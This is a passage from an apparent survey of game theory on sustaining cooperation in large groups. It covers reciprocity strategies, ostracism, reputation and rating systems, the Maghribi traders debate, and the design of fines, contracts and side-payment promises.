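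Strict reciprocators, who keep cooperating only if everyone else does, do well only when grouped with each other. If they make up 10% of the population, one of them has a 10% chance of meeting another in a pair. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are reciprocators is one in a billion. The share of reciprocators in the population now takes the place of the confidence that Rose needed. With r = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, strict reciprocators in groups of ten do better than defectors only once they make up 83% of the population.

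Lenient reciprocators, who tolerate a free rider, need less luck but are easier to exploit. In a group of ten with nine contributors, each contributor gets 1.35 per round and the free rider gets 2.35. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow. This was still the usual view when Boyd, Gintis and colleagues tried to explain cooperation in larger groups through costly punishment in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003).

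Later work has weakened this conclusion but not overturned it. Takezawa and Price (2010), in *Revisiting "The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups"*, replaced all-or-nothing cooperation with contributions of any size. In a talk on the model, Takezawa called Boyd and Richerson's argument premature because the results change significantly when players adjust their contributions to the group's average. However, people given a similar choice in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment cooperated less, which is a reason for caution.

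Relatives are more likely than strangers to carry the same strategy, so reciprocators meet each other more often in groups of relatives. *A simple rule for the evolution of contingent cooperation in large groups* (2016) finds that modest relatedness is enough for reciprocity to spread if reciprocators require only a small fraction of the group to cooperate, but that relatedness must be high if they require nearly everyone to. *Hunter-Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (2014) models hunter-gatherer societies and finds that earlier work underestimated the range of favourable conditions. But it still predicts cooperation only in small groups with relatedness at the high end of empirical estimates. *When is bigger better?* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016), a review of how group size affects helping, argues that several mechanisms proposed for large-scale cooperation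 quickly lose their effect as groups grow.

The evolutionary result is too pessimistic for groups that are deliberately designed, since the founders of a cooperative can all adopt the same rule on the first day. But they must still choose between a strict rule, under which one defector can end cooperation, and a lenient rule that a few defectors can exploit.

### Strategies designed for groups

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas*, studied how much a single player can influence the outcome in a group. They extended *zero-determinant strategies* from two players to any number. These strategies let one player fix a linear relationship between their own payoff and the others'. One of them is a proportional form of tit for tat. For example, if 7 of the 9 other players contributed in the last round, the player contributes with probability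 7/9. Over a long game, this player earns the average of the others' payoffs, whatever the others do.

Proportional tit for tat can equalize payoffs and still give players only a weak incentive to cooperate. When everyone in a group of ten plays it, one defection makes each of the other nine players withhold their next contribution with probability 1/9. Together they withhold about one contribution, and the defector bears only a small part of the loss. With r = 1.5, the relationship must last an average of 3 rounds to deter a selfish player in a group of three, 16 in a group of ten and 196 in a group of a hundred. The strategy also does not repair mistakes, so after a single slip, one contribution per round stays missing on average.

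*Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* also shows that adding participants reduces one player's power to set or exploit the others' payoffs. In simulations from *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015), small groups favoured generous strategies and high cooperation, while larger groups favoured selfish strategies such as constant defection. The 2014 paper suggests that players can regain some influence by coordinating their strategies with others.

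*All-or-none* strategies repair mistakes quickly. They generalise win-stay lose-shift. A player contributes if everyone did the same thing in the last round, whether that was contributing or keeping their money. After one player's mistake, everyone keeps their money for a round. Since they have then all done the same thing, they all go back to contributing.

All-or-none punishes defection only mildly. A defector gains 1 − r/n and then loses r − 1 for only one round. With r = 1.5, this cannot deter defection in any group of three or more, however patient the players are. With r = 2, it can if δ is at least 1 − 2/n. Frequent errors also keep breaking unanimity. At a 1% error rate, players try to contribute in 97% of rounds in a group of three and 90% in a group of ten, but only 37% in a group of a hundred. Murase and Baek (2018), in *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons*, add that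 someone who always defects earns more than the all-or-none players around them.

Murase and Baek looked for a strategy that avoids these weaknesses at any r between 1 and n. They set three requirements. First, if everyone uses the strategy, cooperation must recover from rare mistakes. Second, no other player may earn more than its user in the long run, whatever the others do. Third, its user must earn more than players who cooperate unconditionally, so that such players do not gradually take over and leave the group open to defectors.

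Strategies that meet these requirements exist for two players, but they fail in larger groups. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie all use such a strategy, and Alice defects by mistake. Bob and Charlie defect in response, and Alice tries to make amends. But Bob and Charlie now see each other defecting. Neither can tell whether the other is punishing Alice or exploiting him, so both keep defecting to protect themselves.

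For three players, Murase and Baek checked all 1.1 trillion strategies that use the last two rounds and found that none met the requirements, but at least 256 strategies that use the last three rounds did. They also proved that a group of n needs a memory of at least n rounds. For ten players that means ten rounds, which can unfold in 2<sup>100</sup> ways. A computer program might handle a strategy with that much memory in a compact form, but people could hardly agree on it and follow it. The guarantee also applies only as the error rate approaches zero.

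Boyd and Richerson, Hilbe and colleagues, and Murase and Baek all assume that everyone stays in the group and shares in what it produces. Much of the difficulty comes from this assumption.

### When the group can shut a defector out

Suppose a hundred members can see who failed to contribute and can deny that person a share of the pot. With r = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, they respond to a failure by suspending that member for the next three rounds. A defector gains 0.985 but then loses 0.5 in each of those rounds, a total of 1.22 after discounting. With 1% errors, about three members are suspended at any time, and the others keep cooperating. The same rule works for a thousand members. If the group instead threatened to stop all cooperation, the relationship would have to last an average of 87 rounds with a hundred members and about 250 million with a thousand, compared with the average of ten that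 δ = 0.9 implies.

Permanent expulsion would also deter defection, but at a 1% error rate a group of a hundred would lose half its members in about 70 rounds. The threat may not be credible either. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) points out that expulsion hurts the remaining members if they would rather keep the group large. With r fixed at 1.5, each member gets as much in a group of nine as in a group of ten. But if each contribution returns 0.5 to every member, expelling the tenth cuts each remaining member's payoff from 5 to 4.5 per round, so they have a reason to forgive. The paper nevertheless shows that ostracism can promote cooperation, even when the game has a fixed number of rounds.

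States often exchange benefits in pairs, which makes it possible to exclude a state because the benefits aren't pooled. Pahre (1994), in *Multilateral Cooperation in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared separate bilateral arrangements with a single multilateral one and argued that having more states need not make cooperation harder.

A three-country example shows when a multilateral arrangement helps. Each pair plays the cap game, except that each country has one partner whom it could cheat for a payoff of 3.5 instead of 3. For A this partner is B, for B it is C, and for C it is A. A country resists the larger temptation only if δ is at least 0.6, so at δ = 0.58 no pair can cooperate by itself. Suppose instead that all three will stop cooperating if anyone cheats. A country that cheated both partners at once would gain 2.5 but lose about 2.76 in later rounds, so all three cooperate.

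The multilateral threat works here because each country's potential loss with one partner is more than enough to deter it from cheating that partner, and the surplus helps to deter it from cheating the other. Without such a surplus, linking the agreements achieves nothing. In the ordinary cap game at δ = 0.4, a country that cheats both partners gains 2 and loses only 1.33. If the threat fails and A cheats at δ = 0.58, B and C cannot go on cooperating by themselves, so these innocent countries lose their exchange with each other as well.

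In *The Customary International Law Game*, Norman and Trachtman apply a multilateral prisoner's dilemma to customary international law, the rules that states come to treat as binding through general practice rather than by treaty. They were answering Goldsmith and Posner, who had argued that such rules do not affect what states do. Goldsmith and Posner attributed apparent compliance to coinciding interests, coercion or dealings between pairs of states, and thought cooperation among many states required unrealistic assumptions.

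Norman and Trachtman reply that the assumptions are plausible in some cases. In their model, compliance depends on the payoffs, the number of states involved and how the benefits change with that number. It also depends on what states can observe, how patient they are, how long and how often they deal with one another, and what other relationships they have. The model shows only that customary law could change behaviour, and Norman and Trachtman present it as a source of hypotheses to test.

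Norman and Trachtman's model covers several kinds of good, which differ in whom a state can exclude from them. A government whose diplomats lose their immunity abroad can withdraw immunity from the offending state's diplomats, but it cannot deny cleaner air to one neighbour that pollutes. Ties to other rules matter most for shared goods like clean air. Norman and Trachtman argue that when states accept a rule as law, they make the rest of the legal system depend on compliance with it. A state that breaks a rule about a shared good may then lose other benefits that can be withheld from it alone.

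A smaller group, such as a village, can do the same. If a household doesn't contribute to the flood wall, the village cannot leave that house unprotected, but it can refuse the household a turn at the shared mill. If the mill is worth 0.5 per round to each household, refusing access for three rounds has the same effect as the suspension above. The villagers need to know who failed to contribute, and those who control the mill have to be willing to turn that household away.

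Evidence from rural western Kenya suggests that this willingness varies. Wolitzky describes research by Miguel and Gugerty, who found that ethnically diverse areas had less school funding and worse-maintained wells. School committees there also put less pressure on parents who had fallen behind on their fees. Miguel and Gugerty argue that this is because people can impose social sanctions within an ethnic group, where they know and depend on each other, but not across groups. Wolitzky notes that their formal model assumes this difference rather than deriving it. If they are right, it is hard to predict from the size of a village alone whether reciprocity will work there, because some members may have nothing to withhold from the others.

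## Using records and reputation where partners keep changing

A village can punish a household by denying it a turn at the mill because the same families meet there every week. In a large market, the victim of a cheat may never see him again. Reciprocity then depends on the cheat's later partners, who must respond to what he did to someone else even though they have lost nothing themselves.

### Contagion

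Suppose a hundred people play the cap game in pairs drawn at random every week, and nobody knows whom they are facing or what that person did before. Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that they can still sustain cooperation if each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. Economists call this *contagion* because one defection spreads from partner to partner.

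If Bill defects first, two people are defecting in the second week, about four in the third and about half the market in the seventh. He gets 3 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, so on average he does better than the 2 he would get under general cooperation until half the market is defecting, and worse after that. The threat of spreading defection deters him only if he expects to stay in the market long enough for the later losses to outweigh the early gains.

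| Players | Weeks in which Bill profits | Average stay needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 9 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10 | 14 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 29 weeks |

The required stay grows slowly because the number of defectors nearly doubles each week at first.

Bill's victim may not want to defect in turn, since spreading the defection also spoils his own later exchanges. Glenn Ellison solved this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In one version, everyone starts cooperating again when an occasional public signal appears. This softens the punishment until it is just severe enough to deter the first defection, so a victim gains nothing by continuing to cooperate once others are defecting. Ellison's version also survives small amounts of error.

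This strategy fails if some people defect whatever happens. Ellison warned that one "crazy" player could ruin it, and Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no other strategy can sustain cooperation in a large anonymous market with such players. Suppose each of 1,000 traders has a 1% chance of being a constant defector, so about ten of them are. If Rose decides to defect every week too, the market behaves exactly as it would with one more constant defector. Her decision can change the probability of anything the others do by at most about 13 percentage points. With 100,000 traders, the limit is 1.3 points. In a very large market, the others therefore treat Rose almost the same whether she cooperates or not, so she defects, however patient she is.

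Knowing people's names helps traders only if they meet again or talk about each other. In a market of 10,000 where traders stay for a hundred weeks on average, Bill can expect to meet any particular trader 0.01 times, so his victims can almost never retaliate in person. In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation fails here too if traders learn only from how their partners act. Each exchange conveys a single yes or no, so keeping track of everyone takes far longer than most traders stay.

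This limit disappears if partners can talk before they act. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, partners exchange blacklists and defect against anyone listed. If everyone who knows of a cheat tells each partner they meet, the news reaches nearly all 10,000 traders in about 16 weeks. This simple strategy fails in the unlikely event that a large share of the market always defects, so Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct a more complicated one in which players cooperate only after learning that enough others are rational.

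Wolitzky concludes that the early contagion models were too optimistic, and that large groups need much richer information and sanctions aimed at individuals. Online markets get that information by keeping records.

### When punishing a cheat looks like cheating

The simplest record is an *image score*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled in 1998. It depends only on what a player did, so cooperating raises the score and defecting lowers it. A *standing* rule also depends on the partner's standing. A player who defects against a cooperator in good standing loses their own standing, but one who defects against a known cheat does not.

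Suppose everyone in the market brings their cap to partners who cooperated last week and keeps it from partners who defected. Rose now meets Bill, who cheated someone last week. Whatever Bill does, she gets 1 more this week by keeping her cap. But next week's partner will see only that she defected and will keep his cap from her. She will bring hers to restore her record, and get 0 instead of 2. At δ = 0.9, losing 2 next week is equivalent to losing 1.8 now, so punishing Bill leaves her 0.8 worse off overall.

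Rose therefore does better not to punish Bill, and if everybody reasons as she does, nobody will punish him. If she punishes him anyway, next week's partner damages his own score by punishing her, and someone else must then punish that partner. One act of cheating can lead to an endless series of punishments in this way.

Under a standing rule, Rose withholds her cap from Bill, gains 1 and loses nothing later for doing so. Bill gained 1 by cheating, but he now gets 0 instead of 2 when he brings his cap to Rose to regain his standing. This loss deters him from cheating if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for tit for tat.

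Changing the size of the penalty would not fix the image score, because in the cap game Rose gains 1 by defecting against anyone. Any penalty that stops her from cheating honest partners also stops her from punishing cheats. A penalty can deter cheating without deterring punishment only if a player gains more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, which means that P − S exceeds T − R. Even then, according to Wolitzky, cooperation that survives errors requires stricter conditions.

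Standing works poorly unless people agree about the past. If Rose has heard that Bill cheated but her partner next week has not, her justified punishment of Bill looks like cheating to that partner. Participants must also use the information about past behavior, which language models do only weakly.

It may be easier to give Rose a way to refuse a trade without defecting. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, whose result Wolitzky summarises, show that a record of each player's own actions is enough to sustain cooperation if players can walk away for a payoff between P and R. If walking away is worth 1.2 to Rose, she prefers it to mutual defection with a cheat but not to an honest exchange worth 2. Nobody has a reason to walk away from an honest partner, so observers don't have to judge whether a refusal was justified. A marketplace can avoid much of the problem by recording "declined to trade"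 separately from "did not deliver".

Legal scholars have also worried that bystanders will not bother to punish. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003), in *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, reply that this is a flaw in tit for tat, not in reciprocity in general. They propose *defect-for-deviate*, under which players defect against anyone who has deviated from the rule, and failing to punish counts as a deviation. If Rose brings Bill her cap, she loses 1 this week, and next week's partner punishes her as well. The threat of next week's punishment is most useful when punishing means giving something up, for example when a known cheat offers unusually good terms.

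Mahoney and Sanchirico nevertheless doubt that such a rule can sustain cooperation on its own. The theory requires people to keep believing that everyone follows the rule even after they see someone break it. They therefore argue that law must sustain cooperation as well as help people reach it.

### Deciding what later partners should see

More information about a partner is not always better. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies a very large population in which each player sees a small random sample of a new partner's past exchanges. A few people follow fixed habits instead of maximising their payoffs. In the arrangement that sustains cooperation, players cooperate if the sample contains no defections, sometimes defect if it contains one, and always defect if it contains two or more.

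Whether this works depends on the payoffs and on what the sample shows. The last column of the table applies the conditions to the payoffs of the two farms that lend each other machinery (T = 9, R = 5, P = 3, S = 0), as if many such farms kept changing partners.

| What players see of at least two past exchanges | Condition for stable cooperation | Farms |
|---|---|---|
| What the partner did | T − R < P − S | No: 4 > 3 |
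| Only whether both sides cooperated | T − R < (R − S)/2 | No: 4 > 2.5 |
| What both sides did | T − R < (R − S)/2 | No: 4 > 2.5 |
| What the partner did, but only when the other side cooperated | Any prisoner's dilemma | Yes |

The cap game lies exactly on the boundary of the first three conditions.

If players can see that an exchange failed but not who cheated, each failure marks both the cheat and the victim. When the temptation to cheat is large, deterrence requires later partners to defect against a marked person more than half the time. Because each failure marks two people, it then leads to more than one new failure on average, and defection spreads.

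Records that show what both sides did do not solve this, because players must still guess why a partner defected. When punishment is frequent, someone who defected against a cooperator was probably an ordinary player reacting to the cooperator's bad record. Players then have more reason to expect defection from someone who defected against a defector than from someone who defected against a cooperator, so they punish the wrong people. Hiding how players treat defectors prevents this. For example, Rose can keep her cap from a known cheat without anyone holding it against her later.

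An institution could instead judge players' records itself and publish only the verdict. Wolitzky describes a good-or-bad label that supports cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma if players are patient enough. Players keep a good label until they take part in an exchange where one side cooperates and the other defects, and then they have a bad label for life. Players cooperate when both have good labels and defect otherwise. The label is crude, since the victim of a cheat also gets a bad one, but later partners don't have to interpret raw histories.

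Showing lenders the dates of past defaults can also undermine cooperation. Bhaskar and Thomas, whose work Wolitzky describes, consider lenders who see exactly when a borrower defaulted during the last few periods. A lender has little reason to refuse someone whose default is about to drop off the record. If lenders ignore the oldest period, the record is in effect one period shorter, and the same argument applies to the next-oldest period, and so on until no default is punished. Cooperation returns if lenders learn only whether the borrower defaulted at some point in those periods.

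No display can help if the record doesn't show whether an exchange failed because of cheating or bad luck. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) consider exchanges that always fail if either side defects but sometimes fail when both cooperate. Later partners see only whether past exchanges succeeded or failed. The table shows how much of the benefit of full cooperation players can keep over long horizons when the gain from cheating (T − R) is a quarter of the gain from cooperating (R − P).

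| Honest exchanges that succeed | Benefit kept with changing partners | Benefit kept in fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 97% |
| 80% | 82% | 94% |
| 70% | 65% | 89% |
| 60% | 0% | 83% |

Fixed pairs do better because a failure between two partners hurts only them, whereas among changing partners, a trader who starts defecting also damages the records of innocent people he meets. In the cap game, where cheating gains as much as cooperating does, changing partners cannot cooperate in this model if honest exchanges ever fail. Fudenberg and Wolitzky infer that reputation among changing partners works best for low-stakes dealings. A business could rely on ratings for small purchases and place large orders with its regular suppliers.

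### New identities and retaliatory ratings

A bad record doesn't deter people who can discard it. If Bill can cheat, close his account and return under another name, the worst he faces is being treated as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick, whose analysis Wolitzky reports, therefore put newcomers at a disadvantage by having them cooperate with established members who sometimes defect against them.

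In the cap game, suppose newcomers must bring their caps in their first week while established members keep theirs. Bill gains 1 by cheating, but when he returns as a newcomer he gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 1.8 after discounting at δ = 0.9. Established members could exempt some newcomers from these dues, but they must collect the dues at least 56% of the time to deter Bill.

The dues also fall on honest newcomers. Each loses 2, while the established member gains only 1, so the dues reduce welfare. Friedman and Resnick show that when mistakes sometimes spoil exchanges, free renaming limits what the market can achieve, whatever the discount factor. A marketplace can avoid this by verifying identities, if its members will accept the loss of privacy.

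A waiting period before cooperation can replace dues where there are no records but partners may stay together. Suppose pairs have a 90% chance of lasting another week, and either player can leave at any time for a new partner who knows nothing about them. If new partners cooperated at once, Bill could cheat a different person every week. Starting each partnership with two weeks without exchange is enough to stop him, though one week is not quite enough. The two-week wait reduces each player's gain from cooperation by about a fifth. Wolitzky notes that expensive gifts at the start of a relationship, such as wedding rings, can serve the same purpose.

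Ratings must also be honest, and a buyer who will never meet the seller again has little reason to risk a quarrel by leaving a bad one. When eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other, a cheated buyer who left a bad rating might get one in return. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found strong evidence of such retaliation in transactions from 2006 and 2007, as Wolitzky recounts. Sellers were especially likely to rate a buyer shortly after the buyer had rated them, and more so when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay moved to a one-sided system for rating sellers, probably because of this retaliation.

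One-sided ratings suit a market in which buyers pay first, because a buyer who has paid has few ways left to cheat. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, find that the need for truthful reports keeps the volume of trade low if both sides can gain by cheating, but does not limit it if only one side can. They see strong gains in arranging trade so that one side moves first. Where both sides can still gain by cheating, as when a guest can damage a flat and a host can misdescribe it, a platform needs ratings of both. The platform can reduce retaliation by hiding each rating until both have been submitted.

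### Who passes on the news

In markets without a central record, victims of cheating have to tell others about it themselves. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, ask whether they would want to. In their model, Ann, Bob and Carol each deal with the other two at random times and choose how much effort to make. An effort of *a* lowers a person's own payoff by *a*² and raises the partner's by *a* + *a*², so each gains *a* when both make that effort. Someone who makes no effort while the partner does gets *a* + *a*². People can conceal past dealings but not invent them.

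Suppose each pair in a group of three can sustain an effort of at most 10 on its own. If the third person automatically learned of any shirking, and the other two then shunned the culprit permanently, the threat of being shunned would sustain an effort of 20.

When Ann shirks on Bob, he must decide whether to tell Carol. If he does, they will both shun Ann. Each will then have only one partner left to lose, so they will work at only 10, which is worth 110 to Bob, counting present and future. If he says nothing, Carol will still work at 20, and he can shirk on her and get 420. Concealing is better for Bob at any effort above 10. Because permanent ostracism removes the victim's reason to report, it does no better than leaving each pair to itself.

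Forgiveness restores that reason. If Ann will eventually return, Bob can expect to work with her again, and cheating Carol would only delay this by getting him shunned too. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism does better than permanent ostracism when players are patient enough or the group is large enough. A trade association that wants reports from its members should therefore let offenders return eventually.

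Another way is to keep dealing with the offender but have him make restitution. In *Seeking Relationship Support* (Miller and Tan, 2021), he works hard for the people he deals with, who do just enough in return to keep him willing. The innocent lose nothing by reporting him, and they go on cooperating with each other. This protects any relationship between two people who have a friend in common. It also works when people know little about the wider network, as is often the case. When Breza and colleagues surveyed Indian villages, 46% of respondents could not guess whether two given people were linked, and only a third of the guesses were right.

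Mutual friends can also increase how much someone can borrow. Suppose Ann asks Bob for a loan, and their friendship is worth 20 to each of them. Ann's friendship with Carol is worth 50, and Carol's with Bob is worth 30. If Ann defaults, Carol is supposed to drop her too, or lose Bob's friendship. Ann would lose 70 if both dropped her, but Bob should lend her no more than 50. If he lends more, Ann can default, give up Bob's friendship and keep Carol's by paying her 30 to make up for losing Bob. Carol therefore adds only 30 to what Bob can safely lend, the value of the weaker of her two friendships.

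Karlan and colleagues tested this model in two shantytowns in Lima, using the time people spent together to estimate the value of their friendships. According to Wolitzky, direct and indirect links mattered about equally for borrowing, and the strength of an indirect path depended largely on its weakest link, as the model predicts.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known and most disputed historical example of multilateral reciprocity is that of the Jewish merchants from the Maghreb who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survive from the Geniza, a storeroom in a synagogue in Old Cairo. The merchants sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily lie about the sale price. From 1989, the economic historian Avner Greif argued that the merchants kept these agents honest by acting as a coalition. In his account, they hired each other as agents,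 shared news about agents' conduct and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member until he paid compensation.

A simplified version of Greif's model shows how much the coalition could save merchants in wages. Suppose an agent can steal 100 dinars instead of taking his wage. Merchant and agent part for reasons other than cheating after 20% of voyages. An unemployed agent earns nothing and has a 50% chance of finding work before each new voyage, and δ is 0.9. Merchants must pay 64 dinars per voyage to keep an agent honest if only the victim refuses to rehire him after he cheats, but 12 dinars are enough if every merchant refuses to hire him.

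The model also explains why merchants who had lost nothing would join the boycott. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by stealing again, so a merchant would have to pay him 28 dinars to keep him honest, compared with 12 for an agent with a clean record. Greif described a form of standing rule, under which an agent who cheated a known cheat did not count as a cheat.

In 1994 Greif contrasted the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa. He argued that the Genoese were more individualistic and shared less information, so an agent who cheated one merchant could still expect work from another. Genoese merchants had to pay their agents more, and they came to rely on written contracts and courts, which work only if the enforcers have their own reasons to act. Greif thought this reliance on contracts and courts eventually made it easier for the Genoese to trade with outsiders.

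In 2012, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the letters and rejected this account. They argued that none of the cases Greif cited showed that a coalition had existed. They pointed to traders who took disputes to court, and concluded that the Maghribis combined legal and informal pressure much as other medieval merchants did. If they are right, the Maghribis did not differ from the Genoese in how they enforced agreements, and their history doesn't show that a close-knit community can replace public institutions.

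Greif replied the same year that many of their court cases did not concern long-distance trade through agents. He used counts and individual documents from the letters to argue that courts played only a marginal part in keeping overseas agents honest.

Historians cannot tell whether boycotts or courts kept agents honest by counting boycotts and lawsuits, because an effective threat is rarely carried out and so leaves few records. Better evidence for Greif would be merchants who turned away an agent because he had cheated someone else, even at a loss, and better evidence for Edwards and Ogilvie would be agents who paid what they owed when a merchant threatened to sue. Until historians agree on how often the letters record either, the Maghribis are a plausible illustration of how a boycott could work, but weak support for proposals to run long-distance trade without courts.

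## Setting fines, contracts and mediators so that cooperation pays

A court can deter an agent from cheating without a boycott by other merchants, but only if it makes him pay enough. If we assume for now that whoever applies the rules does so reliably, the remaining problem is to choose the size of a fine, the terms of a contract or the plan of a mediator.

### How large a fine has to be

A defector gains T − R if the other player cooperates and P − S if the other player defects. Cooperation becomes dominant when the expected fine for defecting exceeds both gains. In the cap game both gains are 1, so if an inspector catches a quarter of all defections, the fine must exceed 4.

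A fine that exceeds only one of the two gains from defecting does not make cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. For the two farms that lend each other machinery (T = 9, R = 5, P = 3, S = 0), a farm gains 4 by not lending if the other lends, and 3 if the other does not. If a fine of 3.5 is certain to be imposed, a farm does better to lend only when the other does not, so one farm lends and the other exploits it. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the gains are 1 and 2, and a fine of 1.5 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium but leaves mutual defection as another.

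Inspectors may also fine people who cooperated. If they fine 80% of defectors and 10% of cooperators, defecting raises the chance of a fine by only 70 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. At that level, each cooperator loses an average of 0.14 per round to mistaken fines.

| Defectors fined | Cooperators fined | Fine must exceed | Average loss per cooperator at that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
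| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 10% | 1.43 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 10% | 6.67 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 1 |

In the last row, mistaken fines cancel everything Bill and Rose gain by cooperating. When nobody receives the money from fines, a fine in the cap game is worth having only if defectors are more than twice as likely as cooperators to be fined. Below that ratio, a larger fine still deters defection but leaves both players worse off than if both had defected without any fines.

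If each fine went to the other player, the pair would lose no money to fines overall, and mistaken fines would cancel out on average. Deterrence would be just as strong, because the money Bill receives from Rose's fines depends on her behaviour, not his. But each player would have a reason to accuse the other falsely.

The defector's wealth also limits the fine. If Bill can pay no more than 2, the inspector must catch more than half of all defections. Taking a deposit helps if Bill might refuse to pay, but not if he has nothing to deposit.

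In the public goods game, the gain from keeping one's money is 1 − r/n, which is always less than 1. If detection is certain, a fine equal to one contribution is therefore enough in a group of any size. Such a fine has a large advantage over threatening to end all cooperation, which hardly works in a large group once members make mistakes. But random audits require much larger fines. If a group of a thousand audits ten members per round, each member has a 1% chance of being audited, so the fine must be about a hundred times the contribution.

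### Contracts that compensate the cooperator

Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their own cap after receiving the other's pays 1.5 to the other player. The payoffs become:

| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Bill defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Bill now gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever Rose does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. The payment removes the profit from exploiting a cooperator and compensates a cooperator whose partner defects, so Rose has no reason to defect out of fear that Bill will. If both cooperate, no money changes hands.

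The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument for such bargains in 1960. If people can bargain easily and enforce what they agree, they have reason to choose whatever gives them the largest total payoff, since they can share the gain. For example, handing over his cap costs Bill 1 and is worth 2 to Rose, so both gain if she pays him any price between 1 and 2.

The recipient has to value what the defector pays. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object that is worth less to anyone else than to its owner, who is emotionally attached to it. If Rose values Bill's payments half as much as he does, a payment of 1.5 still deters Bill from exploiting her. But if he does exploit her, she receives only 0.75, which is less than the 1 she could get by defecting too, so the payment must exceed 2 to make cooperation dominant.

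### Why everyone has to accept the terms

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins with a dilemma equivalent to the cap game. Each player promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and neither player can gain by defecting. Such promises may seem to make a joint contract unnecessary.

Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such promises can fail, because players can also use them to manipulate each other. Suppose the two farms each promise to pay the other 4.1 for lending its machinery. Both then lend and get 5. But farm A can do better by lowering its payment to 3.1 when B lends and A does not. B still gains 0.1 by lending, whether or not A lends. A can now borrow B's machinery without lending its own, and gets 9 − 3.1 = 5.9. B gets only 3.1, and the total falls from 10 to 9.

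B cannot prevent this with a different promise, because A can promise to hand back whatever B offers and add its own offer of 3.1. The same is true with the roles reversed. Each farm can therefore get 5.9 by adjusting its promises to the other's, but the total is at most 10, so they cannot both get 5.9 and no pair of promises is stable.

This manoeuvre is profitable when T − R exceeds P − S. Tewolde and colleagues say Jackson and Wilkie showed that unilateral promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That is too strong for the cap game, where T − R equals P − S and the manoeuvre would give Bill only 3 − 1 = 2, the same as mutual cooperation.

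Promises can also worsen the outcome of a game that already had a good equilibrium. In an example from Geffner and colleagues, two drivers are heading towards each other. They get 1 and 2 if only the first swerves, 2 and 0 if only the second does, and −10 each if neither does. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 if he swerves and she goes straight. He now does better to go straight whatever she does, so she has to swerve. His payoff rises from 1 to 2 and he never has to pay the 20, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

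One remedy is to let every player vote on the promises before they take effect, and to void all of them if anyone objects. Geffner and colleagues show that the players can then reach in equilibrium any outcome with the highest possible total payoff, as long as it gives each player more than some equilibrium of the original game does. The farms could plan to accept the two promises of 4.1 and to void both if either farm offered different terms. If A changed its promise, it would get 3 instead of 5.9.

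This threat is weaker than it looks because, once A has changed its promise, both farms prefer the new terms, which give them 5.9 and 3.1, to having no agreement, which gives them 3 each. Voting to void the terms is an equilibrium only because neither farm can save them if the other objects. If the farms could talk again before voting, B might well accept them.

Geffner and colleagues also think it is usually unrealistic for players to be able to cancel each other's binding promises. They instead limit how much each player can promise at a time and allow another round of promises only if everyone agrees. Tewolde and colleagues cite this work and an earlier paper by Yamada (2003) as using gradual promises or acceptance by the players to address Jackson and Wilkie's problem.

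In the cap game, Bill and Rose could each promise, in each of five rounds, to give up another 0.25 if they defect against a cooperator. Exploiting a cooperator would then yield 1.75, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. If either departed from the plan, they would stop and both defect, for 1 each. This threat remains credible because a promise of 0.25 is too small to make cooperating with a defector worthwhile. Geffner and colleagues compare the procedure to disarmament talks in which each side gives up its weapons a few at a time.

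Players may still fail to agree. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, where players vote on proposals, rejecting the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium. Players may also want to divide the gain differently, so Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as an equal split.

Letting one player propose the contract can remove the bad equilibria. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium then maximises welfare if the agents can observe everything relevant and choose from a rich enough set of contracts. With two players, if Rose proposes the contract, Bill will accept any that gives him more than the 1 he would get without one. Rose keeps the rest, so she wants the total to be as large as possible.

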